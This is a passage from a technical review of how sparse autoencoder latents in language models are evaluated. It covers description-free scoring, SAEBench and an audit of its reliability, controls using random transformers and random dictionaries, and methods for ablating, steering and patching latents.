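Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. It also fell with size in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. These averages exclude rare latents and those that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passage. The excluded latents made up 79% of the million-latent dictionaries, so the averages there describe only the remaining 21%, which are probably simpler.

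### Scoring without descriptions

If a description scores badly, it is hard to know whether the latent or the description is at fault. The intruder test of Paulo and Belrose avoids this problem because the judge works without a description and only has to find the one passage out of five on which the latent doesn't fire. Across latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human accuracy. The human judges were mostly more accurate than the model, which suggests that it was not finding patterns too convoluted for people to see. A model used as the judge needs to be capable, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged 27%, when guessing would give 20%.

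In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the latent, but the intruder does so at a different strength. If a latent only signalled whether one concept was present, strong and weak examples would look alike and accuracy would be near chance, or 20%. Llama 3.1 70B reached 51% when it had to find the weakest example among four of the strongest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't be both on-off signals and monosemantic. The results also don't fully fit the idea that latents measure a concept's intensity, because a strong example should then stand out among weak ones, and accuracy on that task was only about 13%.

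Paulo and Belrose also tried a faster method, which uses a small model to convert passages into vectors and then checks whether activating passages lie closer to one another than to other text. After some extra training of the small model, the method's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human accuracy on the intruder test, compared with about the same for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection.

Labelled data can also be used to evaluate features without descriptions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures how far apart a latent's values are for different labelled concepts. Benchmark suites use labels in other ways.

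### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known suite, *SAEBench*, which has eight measures. They ran it on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the language model still predicts well when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Auto-interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a description which passages activate a latent |
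| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents are enough to recognise a known concept |
| Absorption | Whether the main latents for a word's first letter stay silent while others take over |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Whether ablating a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating the latents for one class leaves the classifiers for other classes intact |
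| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology without harming other knowledge |

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations or latents. In sparse probing, the researcher takes a labelled concept, such as whether a text is in French, and finds the k latents whose average values differ most between French and other text. A probe trained on only these k latents then classifies new text, and its accuracy is the score. With k = 1, the test shows whether a single latent is enough to identify the concept.

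SCR starts with a probe trained on biased data. For example, if all the professors in the training examples are men and all the nurses are women, the probe can tell professors from nurses by gender. The researcher ablates the N latents most associated with gender and tests the probe on data where gender and profession are unrelated. Suppose the biased probe gets 60% right, a probe trained on unbiased data gets 90%, and ablation raises the biased probe to 75%. The ablation has then closed half of the gap, so the score is 0.5.

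TPP uses one probe for each of several classes, such as four professions. The researcher finds the N latents whose ablation most reduces the accuracy of the probe for one profession, then subtracts the average reduction for the other three probes. If accuracy falls by 20 percentage points for nurses and by 4 on average for the others, the score is 0.16. SCR and TPP measure only the effects on probes, without running the language model on the edited activations. A high score means a few latents isolate the concept, but the model itself may not use them.

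In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction than other leading designs, but at the usual levels of sparsity they did best on absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30–40% for absorption and SCR. The SCR advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M, which they attribute to the fact that the smaller model represents the tested concepts less well.

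Larger dictionaries generally had higher auto-interpretability scores, but sensitivity falls with dictionary size. Their latents seem to be easier to describe but less reliable at firing wherever the description applies. Researchers who reported only the auto-interpretability score would see an improvement and miss the drop in sensitivity.

### An audit of the measures

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested whether these scores can tell better SAEs from worse ones. Chanin is also one of SAEBench's authors. He lists five properties, or desiderata, that a good measure should have:

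- It tracks the true quality of the SAE, where that is known.
- It improves as the SAE trains.
- It hardly changes when someone repeats the evaluation of the same SAE with a new random seed.
- It differs between SAEs by much more than it fluctuates between checkpoints of one training run.
- It ranks SAEs the same way under settings that should be interchangeable.

The audit covers auto-interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing, but not absorption or unlearning. The original version of sparse probing uses five datasets. The later version, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes each probe by cross-validation.

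**Repeated evaluation.** Chanin evaluated one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different seeds, so any difference between the scores is noise. He used their standard deviation, s, to calculate that two SAEs, each evaluated once, must differ by at least about 3.93 × s for the difference to be significant at the 95% level.

| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
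| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable gap is almost as large as the score itself. The pattern was similar on three other SAEs, two of them for other language models.

**Change during training.** Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and evaluated them at 28 checkpoints. TPP fell during training for all four SAEs when N was 50 or more. SCR at the standard setting of N = 10 fell for both BatchTopK SAEs but not for the two Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin takes these declines as evidence against the measures, since a trained SAE should be better than a barely trained one. But the training runs alone can't rule out the possibility that longer training spreads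 a concept over more latents, so that ablating a fixed number removes less of it.

The test on synthetic data is stronger evidence against TPP and SCR, because the true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations and measured how closely each one matched the true feature directions. With 10 latents ablated (N = 10), TPP had a rank correlation of −0.03 with this match. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at N = 10 but −0.64 at N = 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse when many latents were ablated. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true directions and exact feature values, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on SCR even at N = 10.

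Sparse probing did better. With 16 latents, the correlation between its score and the dictionary's match to the true directions was 0.49 when the concept was a single feature and 0.87 when it was a combination of features. The single-feature test was too easy to distinguish the good dictionaries, since nearly every SAE reached an accuracy above 0.99 while their match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This check could not include auto-interpretability, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

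**Similar SAEs.** Researchers usually want to compare small changes to a design, so Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAE variants, with three seeds each, that differed only in how many nested groups of latents the training loss covered at each step. He then split the variation in each of 34 scores into differences between variants, differences between seeds and fluctuations between checkpoints. The variants accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven scores. In simulations with pure noise, they exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 trials. The seven scores were reconstruction error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, the share of latents that are alive, sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and one of the RAVEL scores.

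The four variants may be almost equally good, in which case even an excellent measure would not separate them. Reconstruction error ranked them in the same order with every seed, so they do differ in some way, but perhaps not in how well their latents match features. Still, with most of these scores, anyone who trained each variant once and picked the best scorer would largely be picking a lucky seed. The measures' rankings also barely agreed with one another on the similar SAEs, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 on the four very different ones.

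Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the measures he audited, and recommends against using SCR and TPP at all. But sae-probes can't show that a dictionary has found the right directions, because probing, like auto-interpretability, depends only on when latents fire. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder, so that each latent fired exactly as before but had another latent's direction, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and auto-interpretability at 0.790, while SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and the RAVEL score from 0.697 to 0.290.

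### Comparing SAE designs

The audit weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs but does not overturn it. Noise in the evaluation is unlikely to explain their reported advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues mostly used N = 20, where the SAE in Chanin's test scored 0.26. A 30% margin on that score would be about 0.08, well above the smallest reliable gap of about 0.03. They also compared designs at many levels of sparsity, and a lucky training run would not help one design at every level. SCR can also rank a perfect dictionary below flawed ones, which is a more serious problem than noise because even a large, repeatable advantage may not mean better latents. The results on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL are now better evidence for Matryoshka SAEs than the SCR results.

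Claims about smaller improvements are much more doubtful. If a new activation function raises auto-interpretability by 0.01 in a single comparison, the gain is below the 0.016 that evaluation noise alone can produce. Differences between training seeds add further variation, and for SCR at N = 20 they accounted for 68% of the variation among the Matryoshka SAEs. A convincing comparison would train each design with several seeds and at several sparsity levels, and report more than one measure.

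Reconstruction error is far more precise than the other measures and can distinguish even very similar SAEs. But SAEs are trained directly on it, and it can fall without the latents becoming more meaningful. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a dictionary of unlimited size could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent per token. It would in effect have memorised the activations without revealing anything about the features they contain.

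## Controls with random networks and random dictionaries

A latent can have an accurate description because of what the transformer has learned, because of patterns in the text, or because of how the SAE works. To separate these explanations, researchers randomise one part of the experiment and keep the rest the same. This control is called a null model because it lacks the structure they hope to detect. If an SAE trained on a random network produces latents as readable as those from a trained network, readable latents are not evidence that a network has learned anything. Similarly, a normal SAE's score is not evidence that it has found the right directions if an SAE with random directions scores as well.

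### How text alone could produce readable latents

Bricken and colleagues worried that latents might reflect only the text, because correlations in the text can persist through the model's early steps. The extreme case is a network that gives each token a fixed vector and passes it on unchanged. A dictionary with one latent per token would reconstruct every activation perfectly, with an L0 of 1. The latent for "file" would fire on every "file" and on nothing else, so its description would have perfect precision and sensitivity, even though the network would have computed nothing. Text also has larger patterns, such as the tendency of words about cooking to appear together. A network that only averaged the vectors of neighbouring tokens would therefore give recipes similar activations, and an SAE might find a latent for recipes.

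Critics of SAEs have extended this with a thought experiment about a network that draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the request into fifty numbers for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers use only these numbers to produce the drawing. An SAE trained on the later layers' activations might return latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", because the requests cluster by animal, and a larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". These latents would be sparse and easy to describe, but the later layers work only with the fifty attributes, and would draw a unicorn if given the right values, even if nobody had requested one before.

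One reply is that language models, unlike this network, do many unrelated things, but only a few at a time. An animal's height is irrelevant to a passage of Latin or a piece of code, so even the variables the model really uses are inactive on most text. A dictionary of limited size also has to cover Latin and code, so it may do better with fifty shared latents for animals than with a thousand separate ones. On this view, the objection matters most for narrow tasks and very large dictionaries.

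### Shuffling a one-layer transformer

To see how much structure comes from the text, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer. This preserved the distribution of individual weights but destroyed their learned arrangement. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations.

Many of the resulting latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX or code, and the team could not find sensible interpretations for these. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does. That conclusion rests largely on their own reading of the latents, although they published the full set so that others could check.

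By contrast, the median automated score for predicting a latent's activations from its description was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one. Bricken and colleagues traced this to the single-token latents, which were more common in the shuffled model and more consistent there, firing on the same token even at their weakest activations. They are easy to predict from a description such as "the word 'file'". Among the remaining latents, those from the trained model scored higher, and those from the shuffled model scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

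An example with invented numbers shows how an average can hide this difference. Suppose 70% of the shuffled model's latents respond to single tokens and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.2. In the trained model, 20% respond to single tokens and score 0.85, while the rest score 0.6. The trained model's other latents score three times as high as the shuffled model's, but the shuffled model has the higher mean (0.69 against 0.65) and the higher median (0.9 against 0.6).

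The team also tested whether a latent's description could predict which next tokens the latent promotes. The median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained model's latents and 0.5 (chance) for the shuffled model's. This comparison is less informative than it looks because shuffling also scrambles the weights that turn activations into predictions, so the shuffled model's latents were very unlikely to have sensible effects.

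### Random transformers of different sizes

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input.

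| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomised, new embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, in the same way |
| Re-randomised, old embeddings | Random, in the same way | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | New random vector each time a token appears |

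For each version, they trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at several layers, with 32 active latents per token and 64 latents per activation dimension. They then had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. Their measure was the AUROC, the probability that the scoring model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

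In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed with model size. On reconstruction, the randomised versions were also closer to the trained model than to the noise control. Loss recovered can't be compared this way, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

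The scores seem to depend heavily on whether the activations consistently indicate which token is present. The noise control has all the trained weights but gives a token such as "file" a different vector each time it appears, and its latents are unreadable. The randomised versions have learned little or nothing, but they give each token the same vector every time, and their latents are readable.

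The reason model size matters is less clear. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific in larger dictionaries. They used 64 latents per activation dimension throughout, so the dictionary grew from about 33,000 latents in the smallest model to about 262,000 in the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionaries had room for a latent per token. But the scores changed little when Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary's size eightfold on Pythia-160M, so dictionary size can't be the whole explanation.

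The result held in several other checks, including SAEs trained on ten times as much text for two of the models. Most comparisons used a single random seed, though, and the team measured variation between seeds only for Pythia-70M. They also found that auto-interpretability scores can fail to distinguish a poor dictionary from a better one. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with only two latents per dimension and four active per token was much worse at reconstruction but had similar auto-interpretability scores.

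### Telling simple latents from abstract ones

Examples published by Heap and colleagues show what the scores don't capture. In the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B, one latent's top examples all show it firing on the word "trainers", used for tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. When the weights are re-randomised but the original embeddings are kept, a latent in a late layer fires on the letters "lat" in a *Los Angeles Times* web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. These latents respond to a string of letters regardless of its meaning. A latent from the trained model fires on "Development" in three passages about economic development bodies, and also fires on "Authority" in one of them.

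Heap and colleagues looked for a number that would capture this difference. For each latent, they took the examples that activated it most strongly and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each token t. They then computed the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation is spread equally over "make", "makes", "making" and "made" has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised versions, entropy was generally lower and did not rise across layers.

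Combining entropy with the description score is a more useful test than entropy alone, since the noise control had the highest entropy. In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, latents that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to have worse scores. The trained model also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, and these are the best candidates for something the model learned.

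Entropy would still misclassify some latents. Bricken and colleagues found one that fires on "the" in mathematical text and promotes words such as "denominator". If it fired on no other token, its entropy would be 0, the same as for a latent that fires on every "the". Yet the network has to use the surrounding words to recognise mathematical text. A better measure would be whether the latent's activation on a given token changes with the context.

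Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained transformers, and they mention earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained model than from a random one. They suggest that language is an especially easy case for a random network because rare words often correspond to rare concepts. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare and is not directly named in the input.

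The result alarmed some people online. The full title of one forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, compares it to a dead salmon, a reference to a well-known demonstration in which a brain scan seemed to show activity in a dead fish. According to a reply in the thread, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers considered the results valid but partly due to the method of generating and scoring descriptions. The published examples fit this view. The description of the "trainers" latent mentions people who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations, and that of the "lat" latent covers almost any noun or adjective. Even a description this vague can help with fuzzing, because it matches the word "trainers" better than the word "the" when either is marked.

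The comparison with the dead salmon is also imperfect, because the salmon had no brain activity to find, whereas a random transformer does carry information about its input. Heap and colleagues note that an SAE latent for "trainers" may accurately reflect the little that a random network does.

### How random layers preserve sparse structure

It may seem surprising that this information survives many layers of random weights. Part of the reason is that layers add to the residual stream rather than replacing it. Heap and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Suppose an activation is a sparse sum of feature directions plus some noise:

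x = Dz + ε

The columns of D are the directions, and z contains the feature values, most of which are zero. If a layer multiplies x by any matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

A random linear layer W leaves the feature values z unchanged and changes only their directions, from the columns of D to the columns of WD. If W does not collapse or nearly merge these directions, an SAE can find the same sparse features after the layer as before it.

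This argument does not cover nonlinear steps, so the team also ran a small experiment. They generated artificial data with 512 sparse features, about five active at a time, in 256 dimensions, and passed it through a random two-layer MLP. They did the same with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance. At the same reconstruction quality, SAEs could represent the artificial data much more sparsely than the noise before the MLP, but the difference was much smaller after it. This suggests that a random MLP can make its output look sparse even when the input has no sparse features. The team also found that SAEs could represent word vectors more sparsely after a random MLP than before it.

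Latents in random transformers may therefore be readable because the network preserves sparse structure from the text, or because it creates sparse structure itself. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect is larger. The noise control suggests that preservation matters more for readability, since there is no reason to expect sparse structure created from noise to correspond to anything in the text.

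### Random dictionaries for trained models

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the transformer alone and randomised the dictionary. Alongside an experiment on artificial data, they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder**: each latent has a random direction that never changes, and the encoder learns when to use it.
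- **Frozen encoder**: the directions that decide when latents fire are random and fixed, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder**: each latent starts with a random direction, which can change during training as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at or above 0.8.

The baselines were trained on one layer of Llama-3-8B and two layers of Gemma-2-2B, with 32 latents per dimension and 500 million tokens of text. The paper reports that they "match" ordinary SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts on RAVEL.

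These figures use the best baseline for each measure. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, are more mixed.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
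| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the ordinary SAE on every metric. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but does badly on explained variance and RAVEL. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on RAVEL but does worse on probing, especially with five latents. With JumpReLU SAEs, the fully frozen versions also fall well short on explained variance, reaching 0.58 and 0.60 against the ordinary SAE's 0.85.

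The gap between the ordinary SAE and the frozen decoder on RAVEL is larger than it looks from the raw scores. The score averages how well an edit changes the targeted fact (such as the country Paris is in) and how well it leaves other facts alone (such as the language spoken there). An edit that did nothing would get about 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5. The ordinary SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline, and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. At Gemma's layer 19, nearly every version, including the ordinary SAE, scores between 0.49 and 0.51, so we can learn little about any of them from that test.

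Korznikov and colleagues also used three training seeds to test whether ordinary SAEs were significantly better than the frozen versions. They made 60 comparisons on RAVEL and one-latent probing, across models, layers and two ways of choosing the random directions. The ordinary SAE was significantly better in 39 of the 48 comparisons with fully frozen versions, but in only 2 of the 12 with soft-frozen ones. A test with three seeds can easily miss a real difference, so the soft-frozen results don't prove that the two perform equally well. But the comparisons do show that the close match comes mainly from the soft-frozen decoder.

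Judging by the evaluation noise that Chanin measured on another Gemma-2-2B SAE, the headline difference of 0.03 in one-latent probing is too small to be reliable. By the same measure, the smallest reliable gap for RAVEL is only 0.004, but the RAVEL scores of ordinary SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments had a standard deviation of about 0.05 between training seeds. The soft-frozen decoder's lead of 0.01 is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the frozen decoder's deficit of 0.17 is not.

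### Why random directions can have readable latents

Korznikov and colleagues scored descriptions of 200 latents per SAE, using equal numbers of passages that did and didn't activate the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.88, close to the ordinary SAE's 0.90. About 30% of the latents in the SAE with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7. The best latents from the restricted SAEs included some for measurements and quantities and some for words expressing kindness.

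When the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen, the encoder can still learn from a trained transformer's activations to respond to a consistent kind of text, even if the direction it adds to the reconstruction is random. Chanin's test with a shuffled decoder showed that the description score can't detect a wrong direction, so a dictionary with a frozen decoder can satisfy the claim of description while failing at recovery.

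In the frozen encoder, each latent fires when the activation lies far enough along a fixed random direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT that the passages furthest along even a random direction often share a theme, so a random latent can look interpretable. The dictionary is also large enough, at 73,728 latents, that some will correlate with almost any common concept, and sparse probing selects those.

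In a smaller comparison, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with completely random ones on CLIP, a model that links images and text. Some trained latents showed clearer concepts at two of the four layers they examined, but at the other two, many trained latents were ambiguous as well.

### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

"Soft-frozen" suggests that the directions hardly change, but a minimum cosine of 0.8 leaves considerable room. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f the direction of a feature, both of length one and at right angles to each other. The latent can move to

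d = 0.8r + 0.6f

This vector has length one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with r is 0.8, so the constraint allows it, and its cosine with f is 0.6. The latent can therefore turn 37 of the 90 degrees between its starting point and the feature. For a minimum cosine of τ with r, the highest possible cosine with f is √(1 − τ²).

The assumption of a right angle is realistic, because two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about ±1/√2304, or ±0.02. A cosine of 0.6 is almost 30 times as large. Of the 73,728 latents, the one closest to a given feature will typically start with a cosine of about 0.09 and could reach about 0.67.

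Korznikov and colleagues emphasise a different calculation, which shows that the probability of an arbitrary feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that the soft-frozen SAE must succeed through "vanishingly small adjustments" to its random directions, but the permitted turn of 37 degrees is not vanishingly small. The calculation shows that no latent is likely to point exactly along such a feature, but it does not rule out partial alignment.

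They also tried stricter limits. For each limit, the table includes the highest cosine similarity that a direction can reach with a feature orthogonal to its starting direction. All the restricted SAEs in the table started with directions drawn uniformly at random.

| Minimum cosine with start | Highest cosine with feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
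| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues stress that probing and RAVEL scores barely fall as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. But RAVEL does respond to learning. Its score rises from 0.56 when the directions are fully frozen to 0.68 when each can turn by just 18 degrees, and that small freedom also closes more than half of the gap in explained variance. A small learned component seems to produce much of the benefit of training. This could happen if later layers respond to the part of the edit that lies along a feature and mostly ignore the random remainder.

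The experiment therefore still supports a serious criticism of the measures, which is that they can't distinguish a dictionary that has found the right directions from one that has only moved partway towards them. A cosine of 0.6 is too low to count as recovering a feature by the usual standards, since the latent still points mostly in its random starting direction. Yet the soft-frozen SAE gets full marks on RAVEL and nearly full marks on the description score.

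Even an ordinary SAE might move its directions only slightly from their random starting points. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions were still close to where they had started, and it ended at 0.86. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs may improve mainly by learning when to use nearly random directions, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

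### What follows when a control scores as well

If random and trained versions get the same score, the score provides almost no evidence that a particular latent is real. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of a dictionary's latents reflect something the network has learned. If 90% of these and 87% of the others get a high score, a high score raises the probability that a latent is real only from 50% to 51%. If 20% of the real latents and 2% of the others have both high entropy and an accurate description, a latent with both has a 91% chance of being real. Finding a measure on which the control scores poorly is therefore more useful than raising a score on which it does well.

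A failed control does not show that the trained network's latents are artefacts. Two dictionaries can have the same average score even when their latents represent entirely different things, as with the latents for "trainers" and economic development. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a rejection of SAEs. They recommend training the three restricted versions alongside any new design, using several seeds where possible, and comparing the gaps on each measure separately.

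Beating a random control is also not enough to show that a latent is real. In the animal-drawing network, randomising the weights might well remove the "giraffe" latent, because the early layers had learned to group requests by animal. The latent would then pass the control even though the later layers don't use it as a unit. Bricken and colleagues' shuffled transformer has the same limitation, since it can show that training shaped the activations but not which parts of them the model later uses. To test that, they changed the values of individual latents in the trained model and measured the effect on its predictions.

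## Ablation and other interventions on features

An SAE is fitted only to activations, so the fitting can't explain a match between the text that activates a latent and the tokens the latent promotes. Bricken and colleagues therefore treat a latent's effect on the output as independent evidence that the model uses the latent.

The independence is limited because activations on Arabic text contain whatever the model uses to predict Arabic characters, so almost any direction that separates Arabic from other text will overlap with it. Even the difference between the average activation on Arabic text and the average on other text might pass the test. Seeing the expected effect shows that a latent's direction includes something the model uses, but the model may not use that direction as a single unit.

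### Editing a latent

Researchers intervene on latents in three main ways, all of which follow the same procedure. Ablation sets a latent to zero, steering raises it or fixes it at a chosen value, and patching gives it the value it had on a different input.

1. Run the transformer on a text up to the layer on which the SAE was trained.
2. Encode the activation x to get the latents z.
3. Change one or more of the latents, which gives z′.
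4. Turn z′ back into an activation and put it in place of x.
5. Run the remaining layers and compare the predictions with the original ones.

The difficulty is in step 4. The simplest option is to decode z′ and use b + Dz′, where the columns of D are the latents' directions. But the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, with an error of

e = x − (b + Dz)

Using b + Dz′ discards this error, so the model's output would change even if z′ were identical to z. Adding the error back gives

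x′ = b + Dz′ + e = x + D(z′ − z)

The offset and the unedited latents cancel, leaving only the intended change. Ablating latent i means subtracting its contribution: x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ. Bricken and colleagues used this formula, and Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend the general version.

The example from the introduction shows how much the choice can matter. The activation was (3.0, 1.3), one latent was active with value 1.9 and direction (1, 0), and the reconstruction was (2.9, 1.0). Suppose the rest of the model adds the first number to four times the second.

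| Activation passed on | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (3.0, 1.3) | 8.2 |
| Reconstruction | (2.9, 1.0) | 6.9 |
| Reconstruction without the latent | (1.0, 1.0) | 5.0 |
| Original without the latent | (1.1, 1.3) | 6.3 |

Replacing the original activation with the reconstruction minus the latent would give a measured effect of 8.2 − 5.0 = 3.2, but 1.3 of that comes from omitting the reconstruction error and only 1.9 from the latent. By the same method, a dead latent would seem to have an effect of 1.3. A useful check is a null edit, which changes no latents and should leave the output exactly as it was.

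*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses another solution, comparing the reconstruction with and without the latent. This also gives 1.9 in the example. In a real transformer the two methods can disagree, because the later layers are nonlinear and the reconstruction has already changed their input. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss) rose from 25 to 40. That is an increase of 0.47 in the average loss per token, which could easily hide the effect of a single latent.

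Keeping the error has a drawback too. In the example, the activation's length along the latent's direction was 2.0, but shrinkage reduced the latent's value to 1.9. Ablation therefore leaves 0.1 of the feature in the error. If an SAE captures a feature badly, much of the feature may remain after ablation, and the latent will look less important than the feature is.

### Removing and pinning single latents

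Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, in which a latent's effect on the logits (the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities) is nearly linear. This let them multiply a latent's direction by the model weights that follow it to get a "logit weight" for every token in the vocabulary. For the Arabic latent, most tokens had logit weights near zero, while a small, separate group of mainly Arabic characters and pieces of them had high logit weights.

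Logit weights can overstate a latent's role, because they may be too small to matter or the latent may fire only where other latents have already made the same tokens very unlikely. The team therefore also ablated the latent. In the examples they show, at full and at about half strength, this made the Arabic characters less likely. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

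Ablation helped to correct the description of the DNA latent. The latent fires on the characters 5'-, which are not DNA but often come just before a DNA sequence. Ablating the latent there made the model worse at predicting the sequence, so this apparent false positive is better described as "DNA comes next" than as "this is DNA".

The team also fixed latents at high values. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, and fixed the Arabic latent at the highest value they had observed. The model then generated text that matched the latent's label.

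In their automated test, Claude predicts which tokens a latent promotes from a description of the latent. Latents also scored higher than neurons on this test, 74% to 58%. However, Claude had seen each unit's ten most promoted tokens when it wrote the description. The test used other tokens, but a latent's promoted tokens resemble one another, so Claude could still predict them from the description even if the text that activates the latent gave no clue to them.

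Bricken and colleagues see these effects as a sign that loss recovered measures something real. It was 79% for their main dictionary and 94.5% for their largest. But they consider such percentages overestimates, because a model with its MLP set to zero is an especially bad baseline. They also reached similarly high percentages by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP. So a dictionary can recover most of the loss without containing most of the features.

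In deeper models, the effect of a latent depends on what later layers do with it. Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent in Pythia that fires on apostrophes. The score that fell most was for the token "s", as in "let's", which one would predict from the text that activates the latent. But the scores of about 12,000 tokens fell at least slightly, and the published plot includes only those that fell by more than 0.1. A reader can easily recognise a sensible token at the top of such a list and ignore the rest. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with latents and found behaviour consistent with their labels, but say they lack rigorous methods for judging whether latents capture the model's computations.

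### Patching latents between sentences

Patching can test whether a dictionary isolates the information needed for a task. Cunningham and colleagues used indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They ran Pythia-410M on this sentence and on a version with "Vanessa" instead of "Bob", and copied latents from the second run into the first. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from those of the unpatched model on the Vanessa sentence.

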